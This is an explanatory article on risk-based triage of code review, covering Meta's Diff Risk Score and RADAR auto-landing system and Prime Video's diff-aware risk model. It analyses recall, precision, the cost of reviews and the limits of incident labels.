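# Risk-based triage of code changes: when AI reviewers decide which changes people read

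## Code review and the choice of which changes people read

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before it takes effect. The practice grew out of the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in these inspections, trained moderators led small teams through the code in face-to-face meetings. In the lighter modern form, a colleague opens the edit in a web tool when time allows, comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for more work.

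AI coding tools now write a large part of new code, and many teams produce more changes than their members can read. Some teams therefore let an automated reviewer estimate the risk of each change, approve the ones it rates safe, and send the rest to people. Whether this triage works depends on how well the reviewer judges risk, what happens after it misjudges, and whether people carefully read the changes it sends them.

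### One change, from edit to release

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders over $50, and customers complain that they are charged for delivery on orders of exactly $50. A developer finds the line that compares the total with 50, replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and adds a test. The two edits together make one change, the unit that colleagues review. GitHub calls it a pull request, GitLab a merge request and Meta a diff. A hunk is a contiguous block of edited lines, so this change has two hunks, one in the file that calculates delivery charges and one in the test file.

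When she submits the change, the shop's servers run its automated tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Her new test enters a $50 order and passes only if the delivery charge is zero. A colleague then compares the old and new lines side by side and might ask whether the checkout page has its own copy of the rule. Once he approves, she lands (or merges) the change, adding it to the team's shared codebase. Companies often release a new version in stages, giving it to a small fraction of users first while engineers watch for errors.

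Now suppose both of them missed that the payment code uses the same comparison to decide which orders need confirmation from the customer's bank, and that the bank rejects confirmation requests for $50 or less. Checkout now fails for every basket that comes to exactly $50. The developer reverts the change by landing another one that restores the old lines. If enough customers could not pay, the company will formally record the failure in its live service as a production incident. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how much breaks when a change is wrong, and here it was much larger than a one-character edit would suggest.

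### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers. Of these, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, and another 39% gave code improvement, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from real reviews, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned improvements. They attribute the gap to many reviewers not knowing the surrounding code well enough to spot deep defects.

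Review also lets a team agree on a design before committing to it, and it spreads knowledge, since the reviewer learns what changed and the author may learn a better way to do it. Another purpose is accountability. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code "secretly". Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) said that a team shares accountability when peers review its code, but that with a language model as reviewer they answered only to their own standards. Approval can have a legal side too. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that uses approvals as compliance evidence while AI agents act through its employees' accounts, so it is unclear what an approval proves.

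If triage sorts changes well, it probably preserves much of code review's ability to find defects, because the automated reviewer still checks every change and people still read the riskiest ones. It may also preserve most design discussion, since few routine changes raise design questions, though a long series of them can establish a design that nobody discussed. The loss of shared knowledge looks hardest to avoid, because a colleague who never opens a change learns nothing from it. When a change is approved automatically, no second person shares responsibility for it.

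Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, denies that much is lost. He argues that coding agents (AI systems that write, run and repair code by themselves) can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, and that explanations generated on demand spread knowledge better than remarks from busy colleagues. He offers no new experiment to support this, and on-demand explanations teach only the people who ask for them. He concedes that teams risk losing the informal conversations that spread tacit knowledge. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must carry legal responsibility, which is itself a form of triage.

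Code review has been losing some of its social value where people still do it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 62% agreed that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Opinion split almost evenly on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

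### More code than readers

The clearest figures on volume come from Meta's account of its own operations. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that in one year the number of significant lines in each change landed by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If the two averages cover the same changes, each developer now sends out about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, though the paper's text doesn't say by how much.

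An outside study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of that drop was in reviews with written comments, which fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%. Approvals without comment stayed near 50% of pull requests, so their share of the changes that people reviewed rose from somewhat over half to about seven in ten.

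The share of changes that were reverts did not rise at that company, and neither did quick follow-up fixes to AI-written code. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since such measures miss defects that surface slowly, as well as incidents.

Approvals without comment are also common in public code. In *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), Reviewsaur counted 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 public repositories and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the 41 repositories it could follow from 2019, the rate barely changed until 2022, then rose by 8.4 percentage points by 2026. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to fix this problem, so it has an interest in the result, but it excluded trivial changes before counting and acknowledges that silent approvers may have discussed the change elsewhere. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate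 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on others. Some of that drop could come from longer changes, which lower the rate even if reviewers write as much as before.

Individual reviewers may grow laxer over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public repositories during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Vendors also cite these numbers. For instance, Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, published by the software company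 Cortex, treats them as a sign of corner-cutting. Yu and colleagues lean toward the same interpretation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved over those months, which would have made approving more of it sensible.

Neglect of human review is not universal. In the public projects sampled for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 that share had dropped towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. The team warns that its results can change direction depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, a choice that can be defended either way. The evidence for thinner review is strongest inside companies under pressure to ship, which are the most tempted by triage. In the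 survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. Developers who used AI to help them review found it no easier to keep up.

### When a change is worth a reader

A change is harmful or safe, and it either goes to a person or doesn't, which gives a routing decision four possible outcomes.

| | Goes to a person | Lands without one |
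|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | The reviewer has a chance to catch it | A wrongly passed change: no person looked |
| Safe change | The reviewer spends time and finds nothing to stop | The team saves that time |

A triage system can be measured by its recall, the share of all harmful changes that it flags for a person, and its precision, the share of flagged changes that are harmful. Adams and colleagues give the example of a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If 20 out of 10,000 changes were harmful, the model would flag 1,000 changes, including 12 of the harmful ones, so its precision would be 1.2%. Reviewers would read about 83 flagged changes for every harmful one, and 8 harmful changes would go through among the 9,000 that nobody reads. Such models usually give each change a risk score based on its estimated chance of causing harm,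 and the team picks the threshold at which changes stop getting automatic approval. A stricter threshold sends more changes to people, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Both ratios count a harmful change as one harmful change, whether it misprints a label or takes the whole shop offline. To decide which changes deserve a reader, a team also needs to know what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a defect, *L* the loss if the defect lands, *s* the share of such defects that a reviewer would catch, and *C* the cost of the review, counting the reviewer's time and the delay. Without a review the team expects to lose *p* × *L*. A review removes the fraction *s* of that loss. The team should therefore send the change to a person when

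*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

Suppose a review costs $50 and a reviewer catches 30% of defects. A change to an internal sales report has a 0.5% chance of a defect that would cost $20,000 to fix. Reviewing it is worth 0.005 × $20,000 × 0.3 = $30, so the team should skip it. A change to the login service has only a 0.05% chance of a defect, but locking out every customer would cost $1,000,000. Reviewing that change is worth 0.0005 × $1,000,000 × 0.3 = $150, so the team should do it. A system that sorted changes by probability of a defect instead of risk would have sent the wrong one to a person, because the login change is one-tenth as likely to be faulty.

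In practice nobody knows *L* precisely, so teams tend to use crude substitutes, such as a list of sensitive directories that always need a human reader. Buenahora describes a framework by Hartwig Grabowski that uses blast radius and reversibility. Changes to interfaces that outsiders rely on wait for human review, additions are merged first and reviewed afterwards, and internal edits that are easy to undo need no human approval.

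People tend to take *s* for granted, but if reviewers are tired enough to catch 10% of defects instead of 30%, the login review is worth exactly the $50 it costs. The figures on silent approval matter here because requiring a human to approve every change does little good when *s* is close to zero. The best argument for triage is that it might raise *s* on the remaining changes by giving reviewers time to read them. This needs to be tested by experiment, because a reviewer who sees 82 harmless changes for every harmful one may stop expecting to find anything.

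The rule also treats catching defects as the only benefit of review. If a colleague's reading of the sales-report change is worth another $25 in knowledge passed on, the total comes to $55 and the decision reverses. Companies that set thresholds from incident data alone in effect value that knowledge at zero.

### Routing, ranking and marking

"Risk-based review" can mean several designs that fail in different ways. In routing, nobody reads changes below the risk threshold before they land. Meta's RADAR, which Adams and colleagues describe, works this way for the changes it approves and lands by itself. If a risky change is wrongly scored below the threshold, no reviewer sees it, so *s* is zero for that change and nobody learns what a reviewer would have noticed.

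With ranking, people still review every change, but in a different order. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 13% of those who described how they use AI in review had it prioritise pull requests. A change ranked too low waits longer than it should, which is a milder failure than going unread, as long as reviewers reach the end of the queue. If they never do, the lowest-ranked changes go unread, so ranking works like routing, except that nobody chose the threshold.

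With marking, a person still reads every change, and the AI adds hints about where to look. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) describes an assistant that comments on particular lines in over 90% of the company's pull requests, alongside human reviewers. The danger is that readers may assume lines without a comment are clean. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of searching for oneself. Marking can therefore raise *s* for the defects it points to and lower it for the rest.

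Marking can become routing in practice. Buenahora writes that at Cortex a bot reviews every pull request and labels it with the human effort it needs, from minimal to high. The bot never approves a pull request, and a person always signs off, so this is formally marking. But if reviewers approve changes labeled "minimal" without reading them, the company is in effect routing, even though its records will show a human approval on every change.

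## Meta and Prime Video: predicting which changes will cause incidents

Routing, ranking and marking all depend on an estimate of how dangerous each change is. Meta has published the most about how it makes that estimate. Its Diff Risk Score rates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident, which Meta calls a SEV (from "site event"). SEVs include outages and serious problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has since described a different design that ignores the history of the code. In both cases the company's own staff did most of the measuring, largely by replaying past changes rather than running experiments.

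### Deciding what to hold back during a freeze

Meta built the score to loosen its code freezes, periods when a company stops landing changes because an outage would do unusual harm or because few engineers are available to fix one. Both reasons apply during the holiday shopping season, while weekend freezes mainly spare engineers from emergencies.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes how Meta's code freezes changed. At first Meta blocked every change, and engineers complained that many of these, such as edits to internal tools, could not have hurt users. Managers then had an expert in each area list the file paths that seemed most important. Meta blocked some changes to those files and "gated" others, requiring the author to wait or give a reason for landing the change, sometimes with an expert's approval.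 A list of paths doesn't distinguish a reworded comment in a sensitive file from a rewrite of the file's logic.

Mockus and colleagues replaced the lists with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. These included how many files and lines the change touched, how well the author knew those files, and whether the code belonged to a core service. By far the strongest predictor was whether the change touched a file that an incident-causing change had touched before. On past data, the experts' lists would have gated 27.3% of changes, including those responsible for 38% of incidents. The regression, gating the same number of changes, would have gated those responsible for 60.8% of incidents. Gating a change doesn't necessarily prevent the incident, because the author might still land it unaltered when the freeze ends,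 and weekend freezes exist mainly to delay incidents until working days.

Some of the weights looked wrong because changes with more reviewers, or in better-tested files, got higher risk scores. This is probably because engineers sense which changes are dangerous and check them more. The team could not show developers a formula in which less testing seemed to lower risk, so it replaced those inputs with related ones that predicted about as well. The score reflects whatever tends to accompany incidents, so an author who lowers it has not necessarily made the change safer.

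The regression's largest trial was the winter holiday freeze of 2023, when it gated 16% of changes. Developers landed about a third of those anyway by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and incidents fell by 52%. Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective", but their own figures suggest that it can't explain the whole drop. If the previous freeze relied on the experts' lists and missed 62% of would-be incidents, while the model missed only 39%, incidents would have fallen by a little over a third. Even that estimate is generous, because the model caught 60.8% of incidents by gating 27.3% of changes, not 16%. Something else probably improved between the two winters, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much the model contributed.

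### Training a language model to score changes

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, turned to language models because a regression weighs facts about a change but doesn't process its text. Their best model was based on Code Llama, a public model that Meta had trained to continue text and code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Meta trained a 13-billion-parameter version further in the same way on its own code and past diffs, along with each diff's title, summary and test plan (the commands the author ran to check the change). This taught the model what edits at Meta usually look like and how they relate to their authors' stated aims.

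The next step was fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a single task. The team used 855,282 diffs that closed between January 2022 and May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused an incident. Because a model can do well in training on such data by labeling every diff safe, the team resampled it to get one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. Each training example held the diff's title, test plan and edited lines, followed by special markers and a label of 1 if the diff had caused an incident or 0 if it hadn't. The free-delivery change in the online shop would be labeled 1 because checkout later failed. The model learned to produce the label as if it were the next word of the text.

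To score a new diff, the team gives the model the same input without the label. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and after fine-tuning nearly all of that probability should fall on "0" and "1". The team uses the probability of "1" as the risk score, so if the model assigns 0.3 to "1" and 0.7 to "0", the score is 0.3. Abreu and colleagues also considered prompting a model to write out a score, but judged this unreliable because a model has no consistent scale of risk across diffs.

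They tested the models on 181,052 later diffs, from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents that each model would have caught by gating the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs.

| Model | 5% gated | 10% gated | 50% gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression then in use | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| 13-billion model, trained on past diffs, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
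| 34-billion model, not trained on past diffs, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| 13-billion model, trained on past diffs, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the team had to feed the 13-billion-parameter model's internal representation of each diff to a small separate classifier, which did worse than the regression. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of incidents caught at the 10% level. Abreu and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on past diffs matters more than size, since the smaller model beat the larger one. The margin was only 20 of 305 incidents at the 10% level and 8 at the 5% level, so this conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The evidence that the model outperforms the regression is stronger. In another part of Meta, whose diffs the model had not trained on, it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents at the 10% level, against 26.3% for the regression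 in use there.

In August 2025, Meta wrote on its engineering blog that a fine-tuned Llama model produces the score, which has 19 uses across the company. One use is letting developers land changes that a code freeze would have blocked. They landed more than 10,000 of these during one partner event in 2024, with "minimal production impact", though Meta doesn't give the number of incidents. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, assigning an extra reviewer to the riskiest 5% of changes.

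### Percentile thresholds

The raw score overstates the chance of an incident because harmful diffs were far more common in the resampled training data (one in six) than in the original data (about one in 430). The odds of harm in training (1 to 5) were about 86 times the original odds (1 to 431). Even if the model were otherwise perfectly accurate, a diff with a score of 0.5 would have actual odds of about 1 to 86, or a chance of a little over 1%.

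Meta therefore sets thresholds by rank. In the notation of Adams and colleagues, P5 lets through only the safest 5% of changes, P20 the safest 20% and P50 the safest half. RADAR uses the score as one of several checks before landing changes without a human reviewer. It applies P5 by default to changes that people write, and P20 or P50 to changes from AI coding tools, depending on the tool's record. Abreu and colleagues count from the riskiest change down, so gating their riskiest 10% is equivalent to P90.

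To turn a percentile into a cut-off, engineers run the model over the past three to six months of changes and find the score that separates the desired share from the rest. This fixes the share of changes that pass, however risky they are. In the 2024 test, the half of the diffs that the model rated safest accounted for 35 of the 305 incidents, or one for every 2,600 diffs. If the company's code became twice as fragile, P50 would still pass half of all changes, and they would cause about twice as many incidents. Meta's reviewers had also read these diffs before they landed, so the same diffs might do more harm if nobody read them. Research on pretrial release has faced the same problem for longer.

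### Flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of incidents

Adams and colleagues describe the score as tuned for high recall. They present their 10% and 60% figures as an example, not as a test result. The 60% is well above the 42.3% from 2024, though the model may have improved since. Suppose developers land 100,000 changes and 100 of them cause an incident.

| | Changes | Cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
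| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

A flagged change is about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Still, 99.4% of flagged changes are harmless, and 40 of the 100 incidents come from unflagged changes. If incidents were twice as common, both rates would double and the ratio would stay at 13.5, because it depends only on the share of changes flagged (10%) and the share of incidents they cause (60%). If flagged changes caused 42.3% of incidents, as Abreu and colleagues measured, the ratio would be about 6.6.

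Most of the false alarms occur because incidents are rare. Even a perfect model that had to flag 10,000 changes would be wrong about 99% of them, because there are only 100 incidents. In slides for a 2024 presentation of *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu gives this imbalance as the reason for optimising recall rather than precision.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what reviews and incidents cost. If, as in the earlier example, a review costs $50 and catches 30% of defects, reading the 10,000 flagged changes costs $500,000 and prevents 18 incidents, or about $28,000 per incident prevented. Reading the other 90,000 costs $4.5 million and prevents 12, or $375,000 each. A company whose incidents cost $100,000 on average should read the flagged changes and, if it cares only about incidents, skip the rest. If its incidents cost $1 million on average, it should read everything.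 Both incident costs are realistic. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Dutch bank ING, cites estimates of $100,000 an hour for infrastructure failures and up to $1 million an hour for failures of critical applications.

### Prime Video: judging the change alone

Meta's score draws on years of diffs and incidents, which a new project doesn't have. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Kurup, Suh and colleagues describe a model that uses only the change itself. Prime Video streams live sport to millions of viewers and freezes all deployments around big events, although only about 5% of changes lead to an incident report. The team wants a model that flags risky changes for a person to check and lets the others go out. For privacy reasons, it also wants to avoid judging changes by who wrote them.

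The model uses 28 features of each change. Some measure the size of the edit, such as lines added and deleted. Others describe the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions nest and how many separate paths run through it. The rest are the type of change (a bug fix, for example) and counts of coding-style violations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, estimates size and structure from the code, so the team doesn't have to maintain a separate tool for each programming language. These estimates are rough, with a correlation of 0.73 with the output of exact scripts on 60 samples. A conventional statistical method then converts the features into a risk score. One such method is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

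Kurup and colleagues took their examples of harmful changes from Amazon's mandatory post-incident reports, in which engineers name the commits (recorded edits) responsible. They began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a change, concentrated on the 40 software packages with the most such cases, and kept only commits whose link to an incident was well established. This left 149 risky commits, which they combined with 2,831 safe ones to match the real rate of about 5% risky commits. They also tested the method on 22,300 commits from 14 open-source Apache projects, where a commit counted as risky if it introduced a bug.

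| Method | Prime Video: precision | Prime Video: recall | Apache: precision | Apache: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.6% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| Random forest (also built from decision trees) | 81.1% | 83.0% | 60.3% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown six examples | 15.7% | 77.9% | 12.7% | 87.2% |
| Logistic regression | 11.6% | 19.9% | 12.4% | 21.8% |

Kurup and colleagues flag any change that scores above 0.2, instead of the usual 0.5, because they consider missing a risky change worse than checking a safe one. But they chose 0.2 because it gave the best F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, so the threshold favours recall less than their reasoning implies. On Prime Video's data, XGBoost had higher precision than recall, catching about 117 of the 149 risky commits with 9 or 10 false alarms.

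At Prime Video, the size of an edit was a poor predictor. A model using only size measures reached an F1 of 0.565, while one using only measures of code structure reached 0.809, close to the full model's 0.846. At Meta, however, the number of lines edited was among the regression's strongest predictors. The findings may be compatible, since Meta's regression had only two measures of structure (total lines and complexity) and Prime Video's model has many.

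The Prime Video model's reported results are far better than Meta's. Applied to the 100,000 changes above with the same rates of error, it would flag about 410 and catch 79 of the 100 incidents, while Meta's would flag 10,000 to catch 60. The model had only 149 harmful examples and no knowledge of the code's history, so its lead is more likely due to an easier test than to a better model. The Prime Video team used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth, without regard to date. Commits from the same week or even the same faulty project can then end up in both the training and test data, and the model may score well by recognising commits similar to its training examples. Meta's team trained on earlier diffs and tested on later ones, which is closer to real use. Oddly, logistic regression failed on the same features,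 which could mean that risk depends on particular combinations of features, or that the tree-based methods learned quirks of a small sample.

Kurup and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the model on later data. They plan to run it in shadow mode during live events, recording its verdicts without acting on them. Until then, the Apache result is probably the better indication of how the method would perform elsewhere, though it also comes from cross-validation.

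### What incident labels leave out

Both models are trained on what a company recorded as an incident, which leaves out lesser harm. The shop's original bug, which charged customers for delivery on orders of exactly $50, could have gone on for years without anyone declaring an incident, and the change that introduced it would then be labeled 0. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that incident and revert rates miss some forms of harm, since developers may fix a fault without anyone recording an incident. Meta's score also covered only code changes at first, although configuration changes cause another large share of the company's incidents. Meta has since built separate models for those.

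An incident also has to be traced to the right change. Meta investigates every SEV and records what triggered it, while most academic studies infer the guilty change from later fixes to the same file, a method with a high error rate. Even at Meta, Adams and colleagues warn, engineers can blame the wrong change when several land close together. In *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*, a 2024 study at ING, Kapel, Cruz and colleagues report that few incident records name the change responsible, because engineers under time pressure put restoring the service ahead of paperwork. The team's automatic method for inferring the missing links did well on historical data, but engineers who checked its new links found many more of them false.

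The share of changes that count as harmful therefore depends a good deal on how each company counts. It was about 0.2% in Meta's data, 2.4% in the 175,000 ING changes that Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues analysed, and 5% at Prime Video. These figures are not evidence that Amazon's engineers are more careless than Meta's, because the three companies define an incident differently and may also define a single change differently.

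Incidents are so rare that only companies with many code changes can build such a model. A company that lands 10,000 changes a year at Meta's incident rate would collect about 20 harmful examples annually, too few to train a model and barely enough to test one. Even with Meta's 305 test incidents, the 42.3% figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

### Chance of harm and size of harm

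A label of 0 or 1 records whether an incident happened, not how much damage it did. In the rule *p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, the Diff Risk Score estimates *p*, the chance of harm, but not *L*, the loss, or *s*, the chance that a reader would notice the defect. Because it leaves out *s*, it may rank a change highly even if the change would fail only under unusual traffic and no reviewer could find anything wrong with it.

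A model with 60% recall can therefore catch much more or much less than 60% of the losses. Suppose that 90 of the 100 incidents above cost $20,000 each and the other 10 cost $2 million each, for a total of $21.8 million. The 60 incidents that the model catches account for 96% of the losses if they include all the expensive ones, and less than 6% if they include none.

Some of the models' inputs may be indirectly related to loss. Meta's regression considers whether a change touches a core service, but uses this to predict whether an incident will happen, not how bad it will be. The language model reads the edited lines and might learn to treat payment code as dangerous, but it isn't trained to rank a severe incident above a minor one. The winter results of Mockus and colleagues give one faint hint of this. Incidents fell by 52% while the operating cost of dealing with them fell by 47%, so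 each remaining incident cost about 10% more on average, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

Meta accounts for how much damage an incident could do mostly by changing the threshold for gating. Abreu and colleagues gate 5% of changes on weekends, 10% when an incident would affect users moderately, and 50% at times of heavy use such as Black Friday. Because the same threshold applies to every change at a given time, it doesn't reflect that a faulty edit to the login service could do more damage than a faulty edit to a sales report made the same afternoon.

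ING requires staff to assess, before a change goes out, both how likely it is to fail and how much damage it would do. But the bank's new model combines incidents of the two highest priorities into a single yes-or-no label, so it too predicts only the chance of an incident. Training on labels graded by severity would help in principle, but the worst incidents are the rarest. If one SEV in ten were severe, Meta's test would have contained only about 30 severe ones. Until a company has far more data, the best way to estimate the damage, *L*, is probably to use an engineer's list of critical services alongside the model's score.

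## Meta's RADAR: automated review and landing of low-risk changes

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) combines the risk score with lists of sensitive code and a language model that reads the edited lines. Four years before the RADAR paper, Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", but RADAR now lands some diffs that no person has read. Adams and colleagues describe the system as a funnel in which a diff must pass every check that applies to it, and a single failure sends it to a human reviewer. Their evidence comes entirely from Meta's own operating records, with no randomised trial.

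### Different rules for different authors

RADAR first classifies a diff by who or what wrote it, because some sources are more predictable than others. The most predictable source is a fixed script, which Meta calls a deterministic codemod. For example, a script could rename a function in the 4,000 files that use it, and a reviewer would learn little from reading every result. Engineers therefore approve the script once, and RADAR accepts its diffs without using the risk score or a language model.

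Each AI-written edit can go wrong in its own way, so RADAR checks every diff. Some of these diffs come from AI codemods, and engineers review the configuration of these codemods in advance. Others come from RACER, a coding agent that follows runbooks, which are written instructions for one type of task, such as removing dead code (code that nothing uses any more). Diffs from people follow a separate path with the strictest threshold.

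| Source | How Meta vets the source | Usual risk threshold | Language model reads each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Engineers approve the script once | None | No |
| AI codemod | Engineers review its configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | 60-day record, daily cap, denylist | P50 if specially trusted, otherwise P20 | Yes |
| Person | Job role, time at Meta, on-call duty | P5 | Yes |

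Each organisation within Meta can change these settings. Adams and colleagues write that one organisation, which they call OrgA, sets the threshold for bots so loosely that the risk score hardly filters anything, and relies on the language model instead. Elsewhere they list OrgA among the organisations that use P20 and P50, so it is unclear how much the risk score contributed to RADAR's record.

Whatever a diff's source, RADAR leaves it to people if it touches open-source code, needs additional reviews, or affects code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. These exclusions partly make up for a weakness of the risk score, since they reflect how serious a mistake would be and not only how likely it is.

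### A bot-written change

Suppose a runbook tells RACER to delete functions that no other code calls, and the agent proposes deleting an old discount calculator. RADAR considers the diff only if the runbook qualifies. According to an online guide to the paper, *RADAR* (2026), the runbook's diffs must have caused no production incidents over the previous 60 days, engineers must have reverted and rejected few of them, and enough must have landed to judge the runbook by. A daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs stops one runbook from flooding the system. Meta also keeps a denylist that permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive areas. It excludes any runbook with "test" in its name too, to avoid silently automating changes to the tests that protect the rest of the code.

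A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety for a runbook that lands many diffs than for one that lands few. In the 2023 test data of Abreu and colleagues, about one diff in 600 caused an incident. A runbook that lands 10 diffs a day lands 600 in 60 days, so if its diffs were as dangerous as the average diff, it would still have about a 36% chance of a clean record. An equally dangerous runbook that landed 2,000 a day would cause about 200 incidents in the same period. For a new runbook, the low daily cap therefore probably protects Meta more than the record does.

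The diff that deletes the discount calculator then goes through three checks. Fixed rules confirm that it avoids the forbidden code and comes from an approved source. Its risk score must meet the runbook's threshold. Finally, a language model, the RADAR Review Agent, examines the edited lines for safe patterns, such as dead-code removal, added logging and updated tests, and for signs of risk. According to the *RADAR* guide, these signs include bugs, security holes, slower performance, large structural edits and a high estimate of the effort a reviewer would need. If the agent finds any of them, the diff goes to a person. If it finds none, its confidence must still be at least 8 out of 10 for every edit.

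If the agent simply writes out its confidence rating, the rating has the weakness that led Abreu and colleagues to reject prompted risk scores, and an 8 may not mean the same thing from one diff to the next.

If the diff passes, RADAR lands it after a delay, for example 24 hours, during which a person can still reject it. The delay helps only if someone looks at the diff in that time. Suppose a monthly billing job calls the discount calculator by a name that it assembles while running. A search for callers finds none and the tests never run the billing job, so deleting the calculator looks like ordinary dead-code removal. The diff lands and the job fails at the end of the month, unless someone who knows the billing system happens to open the diff first. Meta can then put the runbook that made the deletion on the denylist to prevent further mistakes, but the runbook's earlier deletions stay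 in place unless an engineer checks them.

### A human-written change

Now suppose that the online shop uses RADAR and the developer submits her free-delivery fix. RADAR first checks the author. She needs either a suitable job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or more than 10 diffs in the past year. She must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding when the service fails. Interns qualify after 60 days. The diff can't be a draft, have been rejected by a reviewer, or fall under a code freeze, and its automated tests must be in an acceptable state. RADAR then searches the diff for forbidden phrases and file names. The review agent and the risk score come last, and by default the score must be among the safest 5%.

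The review agent ought to stop this diff, because the basket total at which delivery becomes free is business logic. But the agent might mistake the edit for a harmless correction, and the score might rate a one-character edit with a new test among the safest 5%. The diff would then pass the step Meta calls RADAR Verification, and the developer could land it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. Customers with $50 baskets would be unable to pay as soon as they got the new version, so the deferred review might shorten the failure but couldn't prevent it. Deferred review suits faults that cause harm slowly, such as a confusing design.

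RADAR automatically tests each verified diff against stricter criteria. If the diff meets them, it receives RADAR Approval, which also cancels the deferred review. The author can still ask for a human reviewer at either step, but an author in a hurry has little reason to. Meta doesn't require a clean 60-day record from human authors or set a daily cap for them, so someone who often lands faulty diffs faces the same checks as someone who never does, unless their risk scores differ. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a "human-written" diff may contain a lot of AI-written code, because people use AI tools too.

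### Reported results

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, up to 25,000 in a day, and landed 331,720. RADAR-reviewed diffs were reverted at one-third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that Meta created, plan an open-source version of RADAR, and PyTorch (2026) calls RADAR's approvals inside Meta "good".

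Adams and colleagues give the revert rate as one-third of the ordinary rate in their abstract, results and conclusion, and DX's newsletter article *What are code reviews even for* has the same figure. The *RADAR* guide has 1/13. Its author may have used a different version of the paper or misread the fraction. The guide also has approvals rising from 25% to 60.31%, which confuses a threshold with an approval rate, so one-third is the safer figure.

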